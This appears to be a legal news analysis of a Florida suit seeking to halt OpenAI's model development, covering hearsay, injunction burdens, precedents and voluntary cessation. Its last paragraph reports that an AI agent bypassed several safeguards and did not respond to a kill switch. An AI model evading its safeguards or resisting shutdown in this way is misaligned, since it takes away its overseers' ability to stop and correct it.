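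Florida also has less evidence than it had in *E-Racer*, where the judge heard thirteen days of evidence about a company that used fake virus warnings to sell computer repairs, including recorded sales calls and affidavits from eleven consumers. The OpenAI motion cites the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents, a news report, and a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and had also worked at OpenAI. Coxon's post is hearsay. Florida's consumer law relaxes the hearsay rule for trustworthy statements that supplement other evidence, but the state must show that the statement proves more than anything else it could reasonably obtain, and it could call Coxon as a witness. OpenAI could also try to use this exception for an incident report that *Palmer* would exclude, but it would face the same difficulty if its engineers could testify.

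The lawyers who filed the motion also rely on OpenAI's own words. Pointing to Sam Altman's public support for slowing AI development, they wrote that OpenAI's leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". His remarks are good evidence that the company knew of the risks. But they aren't an admission that it broke Florida's consumer law, and a company can support a rule for the whole industry without agreeing to one that binds only itself.

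If the judge granted the development ban, the burden would shift to OpenAI. Florida would have proved its likelihood of success once, and OpenAI would then have to satisfy an independent reviewer before developing any model. Fifteen attorneys general had asked for this but could not require it. An injunction must describe what it forbids in reasonable detail, so the judge would need to decide who the reviewer is and what counts as approval. OpenAI could object that such an order is too vague, but *E-Racer* would weaken that objection, because the appeals court upheld an order for a monitor despite the defendants' complaint that it did not name the monitor or describe the job.

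California's courts divide the burden differently, which matters for the lawsuit the state filed in November. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a government that seeks an injunction under a law providing for one must show that it will probably win. The court then presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, and the defendant can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. A pause in training that made OpenAI lose its place in the market might qualify, and the judge would then have to compare the actual harms. The presumption does not apply to the non-profit groups that sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco in November, also seeking to halt advanced development.

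OpenAI may argue that an injunction is unnecessary because it paused training of its most capable models three days before Florida filed. Tom's Hardware reported that the pause came after an agent bypassed several safeguards and failed to respond to a kill switch. American courts are wary of defendants who voluntarily stop the challenged conduct when they expect a lawsuit, and federal courts require them to show that the conduct can't reasonably be expected to resume. OpenAI has said it will resume training when it is confident that additional safeguards are in place.
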